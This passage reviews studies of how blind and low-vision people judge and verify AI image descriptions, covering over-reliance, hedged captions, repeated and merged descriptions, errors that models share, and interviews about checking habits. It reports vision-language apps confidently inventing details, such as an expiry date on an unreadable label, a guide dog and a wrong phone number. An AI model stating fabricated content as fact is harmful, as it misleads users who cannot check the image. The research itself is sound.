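He and colleagues do not report their participants' eyesight, but nearly all were presumably sighted. They recruited native English speakers in the United States who had a degree and a long record of work on Prolific, and they based the timer on silent reading speed.

Researchers have strong practical reasons to use sighted participants who are kept from the image. For *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) got 59 usable sighted participants from a crowdwork platform but recruited only 16 blind or low-vision people, through email lists. They note that blind workers cannot use the platforms that supply large samples. At that rate, a study with 17 separate groups of 30 blind or low-vision participants would be close to impossible. Sighted people can also judge the same answer before and after seeing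 the photo, which shows what the photo adds.

There is some evidence that the two populations judge descriptions similarly. In the 2022 study, both groups read a Wikipedia article and a description of one of its images, then rated the description on overall quality, relevance and other measures. The two groups' ratings were significantly correlated on every question, whether or not the sighted people had seen the image.

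Blind and low-vision people tended to rate longer descriptions higher, but sighted people did not. This is a reason for caution about using sighted people as stand-ins, because detail is one of the main cues a user has without the picture, and it may influence blind users more. The difference may not be general, however, since sighted raters' scores did correlate with length in *ContextRef* (Kreiss, Zelikman and colleagues, 2023).

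Two people who can't see an image may also agree that a description is good when it is false. *ContextRef* had people rate 204 descriptions before and after they saw the image. Automatic scores that compare a description with its image matched the later ratings better than the earlier ones, mainly because of the descriptions that contained mistakes. The paper gives more weight to the later ratings because people could judge whether a description was true only after seeing the image.

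In *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), a study of spoken descriptions for videos, eight sighted raters checked the descriptions against the video, while blind and low-vision listeners judged whether the soundtrack and descriptions made sense without it. The raters needed sight for their task, but He and colleagues gave sighted people a task that blind people do every day and are likely to have practised, which is harder to justify.

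Participants in the study by He and colleagues judged only ten answers, so they could not get to know the model over weeks of use. It is uncertain how this lack of practice affects the results, because blind users may have learned which of an app's claims to distrust, or may have grown used to accepting them. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that even five badly calibrated examples changed how much people trusted a system later, and that the loss of trust spread to other kinds of question. A score that helps over ten questions could therefore lose its effect after a few obvious mistakes.

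The absolute figures are also hard to apply elsewhere because participants were not told the error rate. People who expect a modern AI to be right 80% of the time have good reason to accept most answers, unless something in the explanation looks wrong. Half the answers in this study were wrong, so accepting most of them led to a great deal of over-reliance. LLaVA-v1.5-7B dates from 2023, and current models make fewer mistakes. The comparison between groups is more reliable than the rates themselves, since everyone faced the same questions and the same unexpectedly high error rate. He and colleagues published the work at a conference in July 2026, and no independent replication seems to have appeared.

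The A-OKVQA task was easier than everyday use because participants could see and compare the answer options, but harder because they could not touch or smell the object and had no memory of buying it. Even Chen and colleagues, who worked with 15 blind and low-vision people, studied how participants could find unreliable claims by comparing several descriptions, not by handling the object.

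## Controlled experiments with blind participants

A blind person who asks an app what is in a can is usually holding it. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) tested how much holding an object helps people handle the app's mistakes. The researchers sent 15 grocery items to the homes of 12 participants. Three were totally blind, five had some light perception and four were legally blind. Each participant also received a phone and smart glasses through which the researchers could watch.

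The phone ran an app called URCam, which the researchers had trained to recognise the 15 products from blind people's photos. URCam was much simpler than a vision-language model. It gave only the name of one product, or "Don't know" if its confidence was low, so participants had no explanation, detail or hedging to judge by. They knew which 15 products were in the set. They picked one up at random, photographed it until the app gave a name, and then said whether the name was right and how sure they were. They did this for all 15 products, then repeated the process in a different order.

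The app was right 76% of the time. These are the average numbers of answers per participant over the 30 trials, with a few trials missing from the published categories:

| The app's answer | Participant accepted it | Participant rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 21.8 | 0.8 |
| Wrong | 3.7 | 3.2 |

Participants accepted about 96% of the right answers, so under-reliance was rare. Over-reliance was more common, as they also accepted about 54% of the wrong answers. About four in five of the answers they rejected were wrong.

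The blind participants accepted right answers about 1.8 times as often as wrong ones. In the study by He and colleagues, sighted participants did equally well with the best quality score, but their ratio was only 1.3 when they had just an explanation. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but holding the product was clearly no substitute for seeing it. In the invented example of the medicine bottle, looking at the photo gave a ratio of almost 20.

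Hong and Kacorri attribute this to products that feel alike. The set included Coca-Cola and Diet Coke, two flavours of the same sparkling water and two kinds of coffee. Touch can reveal when a can of cola has been mistaken for a bag of crisps, but it does little to reveal confusions between products of the same kind. Camera-based recognition is also likely to confuse such products, because they tend to look alike too.

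Participants caught an average of 49% of errors, with a standard deviation of 32 percentage points. With about seven errors per person, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of roughly 19 points, so some participants were probably much better at catching errors than others.

In the second round, participants decided faster but did not catch a significantly different share of the errors. The procedure never showed them which names had been wrong, so they had little to learn from. They also became less certain of their judgements, mainly because the app had been inconsistent about similar products, which gave them a reason to doubt it in general. If the app calls two cans Coca-Cola and the set contains only one, at least one name must be wrong, but someone who cannot tell the cans apart does not know which.

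"Don't know" was easier to act on. The researchers recorded 216 responses to it. In 119 of them, people turned the object to show the camera another side, and they changed nothing in only ten. Participants had no similar prompt to try again when the app confidently gave the wrong name.

### A story that makes the caption fit

Blind people cannot check a picture on social media by touch, but they can usually compare its caption with the post around it. MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Blind People’s Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, studied whether blind people notice when a caption does not fit the post. They first watched six blind people, two of whom had minimal light perception, read 14 tweets aloud on their own phones and comment on them. Microsoft's captioning software had written the picture captions, of which six were mostly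 accurate, four left out something important and four were completely wrong. The researchers told participants beforehand that a computer had written the captions and that some would be wrong.

In one tweet, Hillary Clinton wrote that some people "may say our best days are behind us" and called on readers to prove them wrong. The photo showed her walking onto a stage. The low-confidence caption described it as a man doing a skateboard trick at night. One participant reconciled the tweet and caption by supposing the skateboarder was an older man. She had said she trusted captions only about half the time and normally asked her daughter before sharing a picture. Yet she thought she would probably have shared this one as a photo of a skateboarder, and she expected the political post would have annoyed her friends.

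Another tweet linked to a *New York Times* article on why Italy was not kinder to gay people. The tweet's picture showed two copies of Michelangelo's *David*, one with an arm around the other, and the caption described a person with a tennis racquet. One participant suggested that the tennis player might be gay. Another could not explain the racquet but found the article more interesting because of it.

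These people noticed the mismatch, but they took it as a sign that they were missing part of the story. That is often reasonable, since people do post odd pictures for a joke or to attract attention. But a mismatch gives little warning to a reader who can nearly always invent a connection. Participants also underestimated how wrong a caption could be. The man who was curious about the racquet said he would understand if it turned out to be a beach ball or a badminton racquet, but he did not consider that there might be no sports equipment in the picture.

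Participants explained away wrong captions even though the captions were hedged. One laughed at the software for only thinking it saw pasta and broccoli, and another called the confidence statements the least useful information he received. The study had six participants and a researcher was in the room, so these observations show that people can explain away a wrong caption, but not how often they do.

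### Wording that stresses the chance of error

MacLeod and colleagues then tested the wording in an online experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. Everyone received the same ten tweets and captions, again with a warning that captions might be wrong. Four captions fitted their tweets well, four badly, and two were in between. Each caption began with a statement of the software's confidence, and the researchers randomly assigned each person one of four versions. One gave the probability that the caption was right ("There's an 80% chance that's…") and another gave the probability that it was wrong ("There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but…"). The other two used words, such as "I'm really confident" or "There's a small chance I could be wrong".

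All four captions that fitted their tweets poorly were badly wrong. One labelled an alligator on a golf course as a horse, with a stated confidence of 98%. The captions that fitted well were more accurate, though one described two otters as a bear. How well a caption fitted its tweet was therefore a fairly good cue to its accuracy in this set, but the researchers had picked the tweets and the cue may be weaker elsewhere. People hardly used it. Their average trust on a three-point scale was 2.0 for captions that fitted well and 1.9 for those that fitted poorly.

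The wording did not affect people's trust in the captions overall, which averaged 3.9 out of 5. It did affect how they treated the two kinds of caption. For captions that fitted badly, average trust was 1.8 out of 3 when the wording stressed the chance of error and 2.0 when it stressed the chance of being right. The difference was clearer when people rated, from 1 to 5, how much each caption had improved their understanding of the image:

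| Wording | Captions that fitted well | Captions that fitted badly |
|---|---|---|
| Stressed being right | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Stressed being wrong | 4.0 | 3.4 |

People who were told the chance that a caption was right found captions that fitted and captions that didn't equally helpful. Those who were told the chance that it was wrong rated only the captions that didn't fit as less helpful. This is better than a general loss of trust, though the effects were small.

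It is less certain that the emphasis on error produced these results. The versions in words did not always express the same amount of doubt. When the software's confidence was 25% or less, one group heard "I'm only sort of confident" and the other heard "I have absolutely no idea but my best guess is". Three of the four captions that fitted badly were in this range, so people may have responded to the much stronger hedge rather than to the emphasis on error. The versions in percentages avoid this problem, but the comparison combines them with the versions in words. The trust scores are also hard to interpret. They seem to come from the reasons people chose for wanting, or not wanting, to know more about an image, so a score of 2 may mean only that someone did not mention trust.

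Any such wording also depends on the software's own confidence. Some participants heard "There's no way I'm wrong about this" before the caption about the horse. Chen and colleagues add that the method does not carry over well to current apps because many commercial models do not provide access to their internal confidence, and because one statement of confidence cannot cover a paragraph that mixes reliable and unreliable claims.

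### Long answers to questions about poor photos

The captions in that experiment were a few words long, whereas Huh and colleagues studied how people judge answers of a sentence or a paragraph. In their study, 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people each rated 36 answers to VizWiz questions. Human experts had written some of the answers, and the rest came from GPT-4V and an early version of Gemini, both now several generations old. The raters labelled each answer as not, partially or very plausible, except for some of the sighted raters, who saw the photos and judged correctness instead.

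Blind raters gave all three sources high plausibility scores, averaging 0.84 when converted to a scale from 0 to 1. Sighted raters, who could see the photos, rated Gemini's answers significantly lower than the others for correctness because Gemini's contained wrong information. Gemini also scored well below GPT-4V, at 0.46 compared with 0.68, in an automatic comparison with the sighted crowd's original short answers. That comparison is only a rough guide, since the experts scored just 0.60 on it, but it agrees with the sighted raters' judgments.

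In interviews, the blind raters said that the detail in answers from GPT-4V and the experts made those answers seem more correct. But GPT-4V and the experts also expressed uncertainty more often, usually because the photo was poor, which made raters trust their answers less. Gemini's answers averaged 16 words, compared with 73 for GPT-4V, but raters trusted them because they rarely expressed doubt. As a result, Gemini's answers seemed about as plausible as those from the other two sources, although they were the least accurate.

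Kreiss and colleagues found that blind and sighted people's ratings of image descriptions were correlated. However, Huh and colleagues conclude that sighted people who aren't shown the image are not a strong proxy for blind people, because the blind raters tended to find incorrect answers more plausible and extra details less relevant. If blind people more widely find incorrect answers more plausible, experiments with sighted participants may underestimate over-reliance among blind users, though calling an answer plausible is a weaker commitment than acting on it.

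The worst answers were to questions about photos that did not contain the requested information. Sighted crowd workers marked 230 of the 600 questions in the full collection as unanswerable. One person asked for the expiry date on a packet of non-dairy cheese. GPT-4V replied that the image was too blurry, and the expert said the date was not visible. Gemini gave a date in 2023, although the dataset came out in 2018.

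Huh and colleagues counted how often each model said that it could not answer these 230 questions, first with no special instructions and then with an instruction to decline if the photo was too poor or did not show what the question asked about. These are the results for four of the six models:

| Model | Unanswerable questions declined, no instruction | With instruction | Share of all questions declined, no instruction | With instruction |
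|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% | 47% | 56% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% | 23% | 50% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% | 7% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 14% | 74% | 7% | 41% |

Another count in the same paper gives 59% instead of 82% for GPT-4V without the instruction, so that figure is uncertain.

Users need to know how likely a question is to be answerable when a model answers it. Without the instruction, Gemini declined 7% of the 600 questions and answered about 558, of which about 198 were unanswerable. That is about 35% of its answers, barely below the 38% of questions that were unanswerable in the whole collection, so users could infer almost nothing from the fact that it answered. With the instruction, the share fell to about 27% for Gemini and from the same 35% to about 17% for LLaVA.

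With the instruction, however, models also declined more questions they could have answered. Without it, the crowd had marked 80% of the questions LLaVA declined as unanswerable. With it, that share fell to 70%. The crowd's labels are also debatable. The experts, who spent almost four minutes on each question, answered 99 of the 230 questions the crowd had marked unanswerable. For example, one expert named several jars in a photo of a spice cabinet. Some of the models' answers to such questions may therefore have been at least partly right.

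### Several descriptions of one picture

Repeating a question may reveal a model's uncertainty when its first answer does not. Huh and colleagues asked Gemini five times which side of a control turned an oven off. Two answers were "left", two were "right", and one was that the image was too blurry. One of the "left" answers cited a power symbol and the other a button marked "OFF", and either would probably have convinced someone who had asked only once.

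Huh and colleagues had another model choose the most consistent of the five answers, a common way of improving accuracy, and found no gain over instructing models to decline. The method also hides the disagreement from the user. Gemini's answers about another photo included a ceiling fan, a black blanket and a button, but the second model passed on only "a ceiling fan".

Other researchers have tried to make inconsistencies easier to find. In 2022, Jaewook Lee and colleagues presented ImageExplorer, which lets people explore a picture by touch in several layers of detail. They designed it to encourage scepticism about imperfect captions. Chen and colleagues describe such layered and spatial descriptions as a way for blind people to discover inconsistencies. For instance, someone told that a photo shows a horse on a lawn might explore the lawn and find a label that does not suit a horse. Unlike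 touching a real object, exploring these labels only lets a person compare one software output with another, and both may be wrong.

Chen and colleagues built a system that makes this comparison between models. It sends the same photo and question three times to each of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Gemini 2.5 Pro then breaks the nine descriptions into single claims and groups those about the same thing, treating "a red shirt" and "a crimson top" as agreement. Where claims conflict, it joins them with "or", as in a table with a marble, glass or wooden top, and adds how many descriptions support each. The system then produces a shorter summary of what the models agree on, what they disagree on and what only some mention. In one example, Claude called the main piece of furniture in a room a bed, while Gemini called it an armchair or couch.

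Fifteen people tested the system, all of whom had used vision-language models before. Nine were totally blind and six had some light perception. The researchers chose nine images they expected to be difficult. Three were hard for models to interpret, including a map full of numbers and a chart of references to alcohol on Taylor Swift's albums. Three were poor photos, of a screen, some medication and a baseball card. The last three raised questions of taste, such as whether a shirt and trousers matched.

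Each participant got one description for three of the images, a list of all nine descriptions for another three, and the merged description with its summary for the rest. The assignment varied between participants, and everyone used each format once for each kind of difficulty. They had up to four minutes per image to point out anything that seemed incorrect, speculative or an opinion, and then rated how reliable the description was. Two researchers checked the claims that participants had called incorrect or speculative against the images.

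| | One description | Nine, listed | Nine, merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims reported per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Claims reported as incorrect or speculative, in total | 23 | 86 | 104 |
| Reports of these that were right | 18 (78%) | 69 (80%) | 91 (88%) |
| Perceived reliability, out of 7 | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

With one description, people reported a problem in about half of the images, even though the researchers had told them to look for problems and had chosen difficult images. With the merged version, they reported almost five times as many problems. Of the 81 additional reports of incorrect or speculative claims, 73 were right, so people were not objecting at random. The accuracy of these reports rose from 78% to 88%, but the first figure rests on only 23 reports, so the rise is too uncertain to count as an improvement. There is no sign that accuracy fell.

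People gave mostly different reasons for their reports when they had several descriptions instead of one. With one description, they cited a lack of detail for 13 of 24 reports, suggestive or uncertain language for five, experience with such models for four and other reasons for two. With several, they cited differences between the descriptions for 97 of 101 reports in the list format and 112 of 118 in the merged format. The descriptions still contained vague and hedged passages, but people rarely cited them.

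The older cues' performance shows why. One participant complained that a description of the medication omitted the dosage and ingredients, and another that a description of a graph did not mention the x-axis. These omissions made the descriptions less useful but did not make their statements less true, and leaving out a dose is correct when the model cannot read it.

Both hedges and their absence misled participants. One participant judged a description of the Taylor Swift chart very reliable because it contained no words such as "perhaps" and "sounded more factual". The description was among those with the most factual errors. Another participant heard that a picture "appears to be" a baseball card and then, without any hedge, that the card was from the Phillies. She asked why the model was unsure that it was a baseball card. The model was right about that, but the dataset's caption identifies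 the man on the card as a member of the Padres.

Experience was a better guide, at least for some people. Two participants who had used these tools extensively distrusted the numbers in the description of the map because they had learned that models often get numbers wrong. Such experience helps people know when to be wary of numbers but cannot show which number is wrong, whereas a disagreement between descriptions can. A disagreement may also show what to check in some other way. When the models disagreed about whether a medicine bottle was square or round, one man pointed out that he could tell if he had the bottle in his hand.

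The format also mattered, even though the list and the merged version came from the same kind of material. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list contained too much information. They had to remember one description while a screen reader read out the next, much as the listeners in González and colleagues' experiment had to follow a whole passage by ear. Eleven participants ranked the short summary first. But three found the full merged description overwhelming, and the model that merges the descriptions can introduce new errors.

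### What the counts leave out

Chen and colleagues did not report how many unreliable claims each text contained, so we cannot calculate what share of those claims participants caught. The share matters because nine descriptions contain more claims than one, and probably more errors. The merged version keeps every distinct claim, including the wrong ones.

People correctly reported 0.4 incorrect or speculative claims per image with one description and about 2.0 with the merged version. If a single description contained two such claims on average and the merged version contained ten, people caught 20% in both cases, and the improvement came entirely from having more such claims to find. If the merged version contained only four, they caught 50% of them. The truth may well lie in between, since the reasons people gave show that they did use the comparison.

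The task also made the merged version easier in a way that everyday use might not. Its summary had a section headed "Disagreements", and participants who wanted to report unreliable claims could begin by reading it out. Showing disagreements is the system's purpose and a real benefit, but participants could report one without knowing which side was right.

The fall in perceived reliability is similarly hard to judge. A rating of 5.78 out of 7 was probably too high for descriptions of images selected for their difficulty. It is unclear whether 3.93 was about right or too low, because the study has no corresponding measure of how reliable the descriptions were. Participants were also rating different texts, and a description that says a table could be marble, glass or wood is bound to seem less reliable than one that says it is marble.

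The study had no easy images, so it shows that people lose trust when they see disagreement but not that they keep it when it is warranted. Testing clear photos that all the models described correctly would help to settle this. If people still rated the merged version at about 4, the system would be making them suspicious in general, whereas a rating of 6 would mean their trust was following the quality of the descriptions.

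Even easy images may cause problems, because descriptions differ in what they mention as well as in what they claim. The map gave a number for every European country, and each description included only some of them. One participant flagged the number for Romania as unreliable because only some of the models had mentioned it, although it was correct. Any detailed photo contains many things a model might not mention, so a user who treats omission as disagreement, as she did, will doubt many true claims, especially the most specific ones.

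A better test would give every participant the same description of each image, with a known number of errors, and show only some participants how it differed from other descriptions. Half of the images would be easy. The researchers could then count how many errors each group caught and how many true claims each group rejected.

### Errors that models share

When participants had several descriptions, they relied on differences between them for about 95% of their reports, so they would probably have missed almost any error that all nine descriptions contained. They also took agreement as evidence that the descriptions were correct. One woman said that the list of agreements made her feel "pretty secure". Whether agreement justifies that confidence depends on why models make errors.

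Suppose three models each answer a question about a photo, and each is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose also that models that are wrong all give the same wrong answer, as they might if the only plausible doses were 6mg and 8mg. If their errors are independent, the probabilities of a unanimous answer are

all right: 0.8³ = 0.512

all wrong: 0.2³ = 0.008

The models agree 52% of the time, and when they do, their answer is wrong in about 1.5% of cases (0.008/0.52). The man with the medicine bottle, who needed to be 90% sure, could safely rely on a unanimous answer.

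Now suppose that half of each model's errors come from one shared cause, such as glare across the label, which occurs in 10% of photos and makes all three models wrong. In the other 90%, each model must be wrong independently about 11.1% of the time to keep its total error rate at 20% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111 = 0.2). The probabilities become

all right: 0.9 × 0.889³ ≈ 0.632

all wrong: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111³ ≈ 0.101

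A unanimous answer is now wrong in 0.101/0.733 of cases, or about 14%. The models are individually as accurate as before and agree more often, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. With an 86% chance that the answer is right, the man should leave the bottle alone.

The assumption about identical wrong answers hardly affects the second result. If independent errors always produced different wrong answers, the models could agree on a mistake only because of the shared cause, and unanimous answers would still be wrong about 14% of the time. In the first case, there would be no unanimous errors. The shared cause therefore produces most of the unanimous errors in the second case, and adding more models would not remove it. With 100 models, nearly every unanimous answer would be wrong.

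That last figure follows from the arithmetic. Among 100 models that each make occasional independent mistakes, at least one will almost always dissent from the right answer, so they rarely all agree unless something has misled them all. The effect is smaller with three models. When two outvote the third in the second example, the majority is right 89% of the time, slightly more often than a unanimous answer, because the dissent shows that the shared cause of error is absent. In practice, glare may mislead two models and spare the third, so this example is not a reason to prefer a split vote. But it does show that a count such as "9 of 9" is not a probability of being right, even if an app displays it as "100%".

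The researchers did not measure how often their models shared errors. Each model wrote three of the nine descriptions, so they were not nine independent opinions. All nine also described the same photo, which probably matters because poor photos made all four models Garg and colleagues tested less accurate. Models may also share errors because they were trained on similar data or because the user's question suggested an answer.

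Partial agreement can mislead as well. One VizWiz user asked for the make and model of a car. In the answers that Huh and colleagues collected, GPT-4V said it appeared to be a Chevrolet Corvette, Gemini said it was a Chevrolet Cavalier, and the human expert thought it was a Chrysler. A user who compared the two AI answers would rightly doubt the car's model but would probably feel surer that it was a Chevrolet.

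## What blind people say they do

Researchers have interviewed people about how they decide what to check in daily life, where no experimenter makes that decision for them. Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024), in *Misfitting With AI*, interviewed 26 people in the United States, of whom 13 had no light perception, 12 had some and one had low vision. Before each interview, the researchers asked for examples of app answers that the person trusted, doubted or felt unsure about. Adnin and Das (2024), in *I look at it as the king of knowledge*, interviewed 19 blind people and watched them use chatbots and Be My AI. Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, interviewed 20 blind people who use screen readers, and also studied a blind co-author's records of his own use.

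The interviews took place between September 2023 and September 2024, so the errors participants described are out of date, but the ways of checking for them probably aren't. Only seven of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed used Be My AI, and many of the interviewees' stories are about older apps that read text aloud or name an object but can't answer questions. All the participants were current users, so people who gave up on the apps because of errors are missing. Many were also unusually experienced, and eleven of Adnin and Das's 19 participants had some programming experience.

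### Deciding whether to check

Blind people don't check every answer. Adnin and Das found that four things affected whether they checked: the context, the stakes, how easy the answer was to check and how believable it seemed. In their example, someone who is cooking has more reason to check a label's allergens than its heating time. These factors can conflict. A person may check a believable answer because a mistake would be serious, or accept a doubtful one because no sighted person is around to check it.

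These are roughly the quantities in the earlier calculation of what a check is worth, except that people use how believable the answer is to estimate the probability that it is right. They therefore seem to weigh the right things, but believability is a poor estimate of that probability, as He and colleagues found when they measured plausibility.

Even participants who were sceptical of AI in general tended to trust Be My AI's descriptions. They found the descriptions detailed enough and liked not having to ask a sighted person. Wanting to manage alone is a good reason to see asking for help as a drawback, but it doesn't make a description more likely to be right.

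Many people reduce the risk of relying on a wrong answer by choosing what to ask. Participants in the study by Alharbi and colleagues avoided using AI to find dropped objects or look for stains on clothes, because errors were likely and hard to detect. They preferred questions whose answers they already roughly knew. One person tried Be My AI in a familiar bar, and it listed brands that the bar didn't sell. The person thought the app had recognised one bottle of tequila and made up the one next to it.

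Tests like this show users whether the app is right, which they often can't find out in ordinary use. But an app has limited value if people use it only when they already know the answer. A blind person might want it to find a stain on a shirt, for example.

Blind people can recognise some errors from the wording alone. People who use text-reading apps are used to hearing "dot corn" for "dot com", because the software mistakes the letter m for r and n. One participant heard "Heetos" and knew it meant Cheetos. An error about a date on a work document was more dangerous because it sounded plausible. The date was written "10/01" and meant 10 January, but the app said that the paperwork was due by October 1st. Vision-language models are designed to write fluent sentences, so fewer of their errors probably show up as odd wording.

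### Ways of checking and what they cost

The easiest checks use senses other than sight. One participant shakes cans to tell beans from corn or tomatoes. Another felt corn on the cob through the cellophane of a package that an app had said might be an ice pop or an ice cream bar. A third rejected "light blue" for a dress shirt because the material felt like the lavender one's. These checks take seconds, but they depend on already knowing the object. One of the people Tang and colleagues interviewed was about to microwave a package that Seeing AI had called a hot pie when he realised it was macaroni and cheese.

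Checking with a second app takes a little more time and may not resolve the doubt. One person photographed a room with two apps. One app reported a clock and the other a hat, and the person wondered whether the object was either. Another person, looking for a setting on a grill, knew from memory that Be My AI had listed the buttons in the wrong order. Seeing AI could not help because the buttons had symbols instead of text.

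People also question the app about its answers. Adnin and Das gave participants a photo of a man with a white cane walking a dog, which Be My AI described as a guide dog that appeared to be a Rottweiler. Three participants doubted the breed, one because guide dogs are rarely Rottweilers. Another asked the app if it was sure and got a confident reply. When he told it to prove that the dog was a guide dog, it replied that it had assumed so because of the cane.

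Nothing in the photo identified the dog as a guide dog, so the mismatch was a useful cue, but it first led people to suspect the breed rather than the guide dog claim. They discovered the problem when they asked the app for evidence, but not when they asked whether it was sure. The description also put the cane and the lead in the wrong hands. Be My AI made that mistake consistently, so a user who repeated the question would have taken the same answer as confirmation.

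Tang's blind co-author tried changing the scene instead. While using Be My AI to learn about a radiator's control panel, he switched its buttons on and off several times and reworded his questions to see whether the descriptions matched the changes. In principle, this test can catch a description that stays the same when the panel changes, but the user has to know what the change should look like. He discovered the errors only when he checked with his partner. For example, the app had described the power button as green when it was unlit. After that he no longer fully trusted its answers.

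Checking with a sighted person can be as simple as asking the driver on the way to university what colour a shirt is. But Tang and colleagues found that people hesitated to call a volunteer, even from within the same app, because the quality of help varied and they had already spent time on the AI. Some said helpers were anxious around blind people or assumed blind people could not do things. Sighted helpers can also be wrong. In one story, a trained Aira agent confirmed an AI description of hands on a braille book, but the object looked more like a sheet of candy buttons, which are small dots of sugar stuck to paper.

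Asking a neighbour or another app for a second opinion on a bank letter also means giving up some privacy. *The AI Quagmire* (Silverman, Whistler and colleagues, 2026) reports an American Foundation for the Blind survey of 1,735 adults in the United States who use AI, of whom 368 were blind or had low vision. Among blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe images, 60% would rather have an AI than a person read them sensitive information if the tool neither saved nor shared the pictures. Only 16% preferred the AI if it would share the pictures with a technology company.

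### A vending machine and a phone number

One of the people Alharbi and colleagues interviewed worked in a school and used Be My AI to find out what was in the staff room. The app mentioned a vending machine. The participant doubted this because they had worked in several schools and never come across one in a staff room, not because of how the description was worded.

When a colleague opened the door and started talking to other teachers, the participant waited for them to finish, then asked whether there was a vending machine. There was, so the participant accepted the description without calling a volunteer or taking another photo. The check took a short wait and one casual question, and skipping it would have done little harm.

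The same person also used Be My AI to read the extension number on their work phone, so that their family could call in an emergency. A wrong extension can look as plausible as the correct one, and the participant mentions nothing suspicious about the answer. They checked it because of what might happen if it was wrong. When they dialled the number to see whether the office phone would ring, they reached the school counsellor instead.

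That call took about a minute and briefly interrupted the counsellor. It showed that the number was wrong, but not what the right one was. When the participant told Be My AI about the mistake, it apologised.

Someone who checked only surprising answers would have confirmed the vending machine answer, which was right, but missed the wrong answer and given their family the counsellor's number. Two cases can't show how often this happens, but they show why high stakes are sometimes a reason to check an answer even when it sounds fine.

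### What users think the tools are

Adnin and Das also asked people how they thought the tools worked. Most believed that chatbots searched the internet, and some thought they looked up answers in an enormous database. One of them called ChatGPT "the king of knowledge" and assumed that no answer could be found if it didn't have one. Both beliefs encouraged people to trust the tools with factual questions. Four participants instead described the tools as machines that predict words.

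These beliefs were mainly about text, so their effect on visual questions is inferred. Someone who thinks the app searches for an answer may expect it to report that it found nothing when a medicine label is unreadable. But the model generates its answer one token at a time, so it can always produce a dose, even when it can't read the label.

But understanding the technology better didn't necessarily make people cautious. Two of the four who knew about word prediction put ChatGPT's accuracy on broad points at 90% and 99.999%. People can know how a model works without knowing how often it is wrong, and few get organised help with learning either. In the American Foundation for the Blind's survey, 92% of participants had learned to use AI by trying it out, and only 9% had taken an online course, though 37% would have liked to.

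When a description was wrong, everyone Adnin and Das interviewed first blamed a poor photo or something in it that was hard to make out. One participant suggested that the picture of the man and the dog had been flipped during the upload, which would have explained the swapped hands, but the picture had not been flipped.

Adnin and Das interpret this as a tendency to play down the tools' limits. Blaming the photo is often reasonable, though, since all the models that Garg and colleagues tested did much worse with poor photos. But a blind user can't easily tell whether the photo or the model caused the error. Someone who wrongly blames the photo may keep retaking it and get the same wrong answer each time.

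Some participants in both studies corrected the app during a conversation, hoping it would learn. The app's apology for the phone number may have encouraged this. But when Be My AI called another user's white cane a hiking pole and the user asked which of the two it was, the app repeated its answer. The app was wrong in both cases, so neither an apology nor a repeated answer is a reliable sign of who is right.

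### The errors people find out about

The American Foundation for the Blind's survey asked whether AI mistakes had ever hurt people or made their lives harder. Among those who used AI for visual descriptions, 91 people with disabilities and 15 without said yes. These are about 19% and 9% of such users, respectively, estimated from the share of each group that used the descriptions.

Users with disabilities were more likely than users without disabilities to call visual descriptions mostly accurate (56.3% compared with 46.4%). They were less likely to say the same of automatic captions (50.5% compared with 58.5%). Silverman and colleagues suggest that people with disabilities are better at detecting errors in captions than in visual descriptions.

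That would make sense for blind people, but the evidence is indirect. The ratings cover everyone with a disability, and at least a fifth of the disabled people who used visual descriptions were neither blind nor had low vision. The two groups may also have used different apps for different purposes. The greater harm is consistent with the higher ratings, since people who depend on descriptions can be hurt by them more often, and a sighted person can often discard a wrong one before acting on it.

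One survey participant used AI to read the directions on a tube of skin medication, and the answer was to chew four tablets twice a day. Another used AI for help with a tax form and would have made serious mistakes without checking the information with a person. They were able to report these errors because the first was absurd and the second came up in a check. If the first answer had been to apply the medication four times a day instead of twice, the participant might not have noticed the error.

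Interviews can reveal cues and methods that an experimenter might not think of, such as dialling a number to see which phone rings. They cannot show how often the methods work, because people can describe only the errors they discovered. In Hong and Kacorri's experiment, participants accepted about half of the wrong answers even while holding the objects. Silverman and colleagues mention that blind and low-vision people asked sighted people to verify descriptions, but their results do not show how many did.

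### Too much trust, or tools made for sighted people?

Some researchers conclude that blind users trust AI too much and that apps should encourage doubt. MacLeod and colleagues therefore tested wording that stressed the chance of error. Adnin and Das noticed that users generally played down the risk of fabricated answers, and they propose that apps compare answers from repeated attempts or several tools and summarise the inconsistencies. Too much trust would explain why detail persuaded even the sceptics, and it fits the survey finding that disabled users rated descriptions as more accurate than other users did.

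Alharbi and colleagues draw on misfitting, an idea from disability studies that Rosemarie Garland-Thomson developed to describe a mismatch between a body and its surroundings. The same wheelchair user fits a building with a lift and misfits one with only stairs. Similarly, developers usually train computer vision on pictures taken by sighted people, and it becomes less accurate when blind people use it. On this view, blind people who shake a can or compare two apps are using expertise to make up for faults in the tool. Alharbi and colleagues also question whether blind people should have to do this work.

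Tang and colleagues likewise describe users as skilled, and use the term "everyday uncertainty" for a habit of treating all information as provisional, whether it comes from an app or a sighted person. One participant used AI to choose photos to share online and didn't mind if it got the species of a tree wrong, as long as it could tell scenery from people. Another expected about half of a chatbot's links to be dead or wrong, but used its answers to find search terms.

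The second interpretation better explains why certain failures recur. When one person tried to hear the recipe on a brownie box, the app read straight across the columns and mixed the recipe with the nutrition information. Warning people that AI makes mistakes would not have made the recipe readable. Apps also struggled with Arabic, Korean and Khmer, and one described the crown of a Cambodian dancer pictured on a T-shirt as an animal.

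But the evidence of skill comes mostly from cases where people already knew something about the answer. The owner of the T-shirt, for example, knew that none of their shirts had an animal on it. Treating information as provisional also works better for choosing a photo to share, which can be worth sharing under several descriptions, than for reading a medicine label, which states only one dose.

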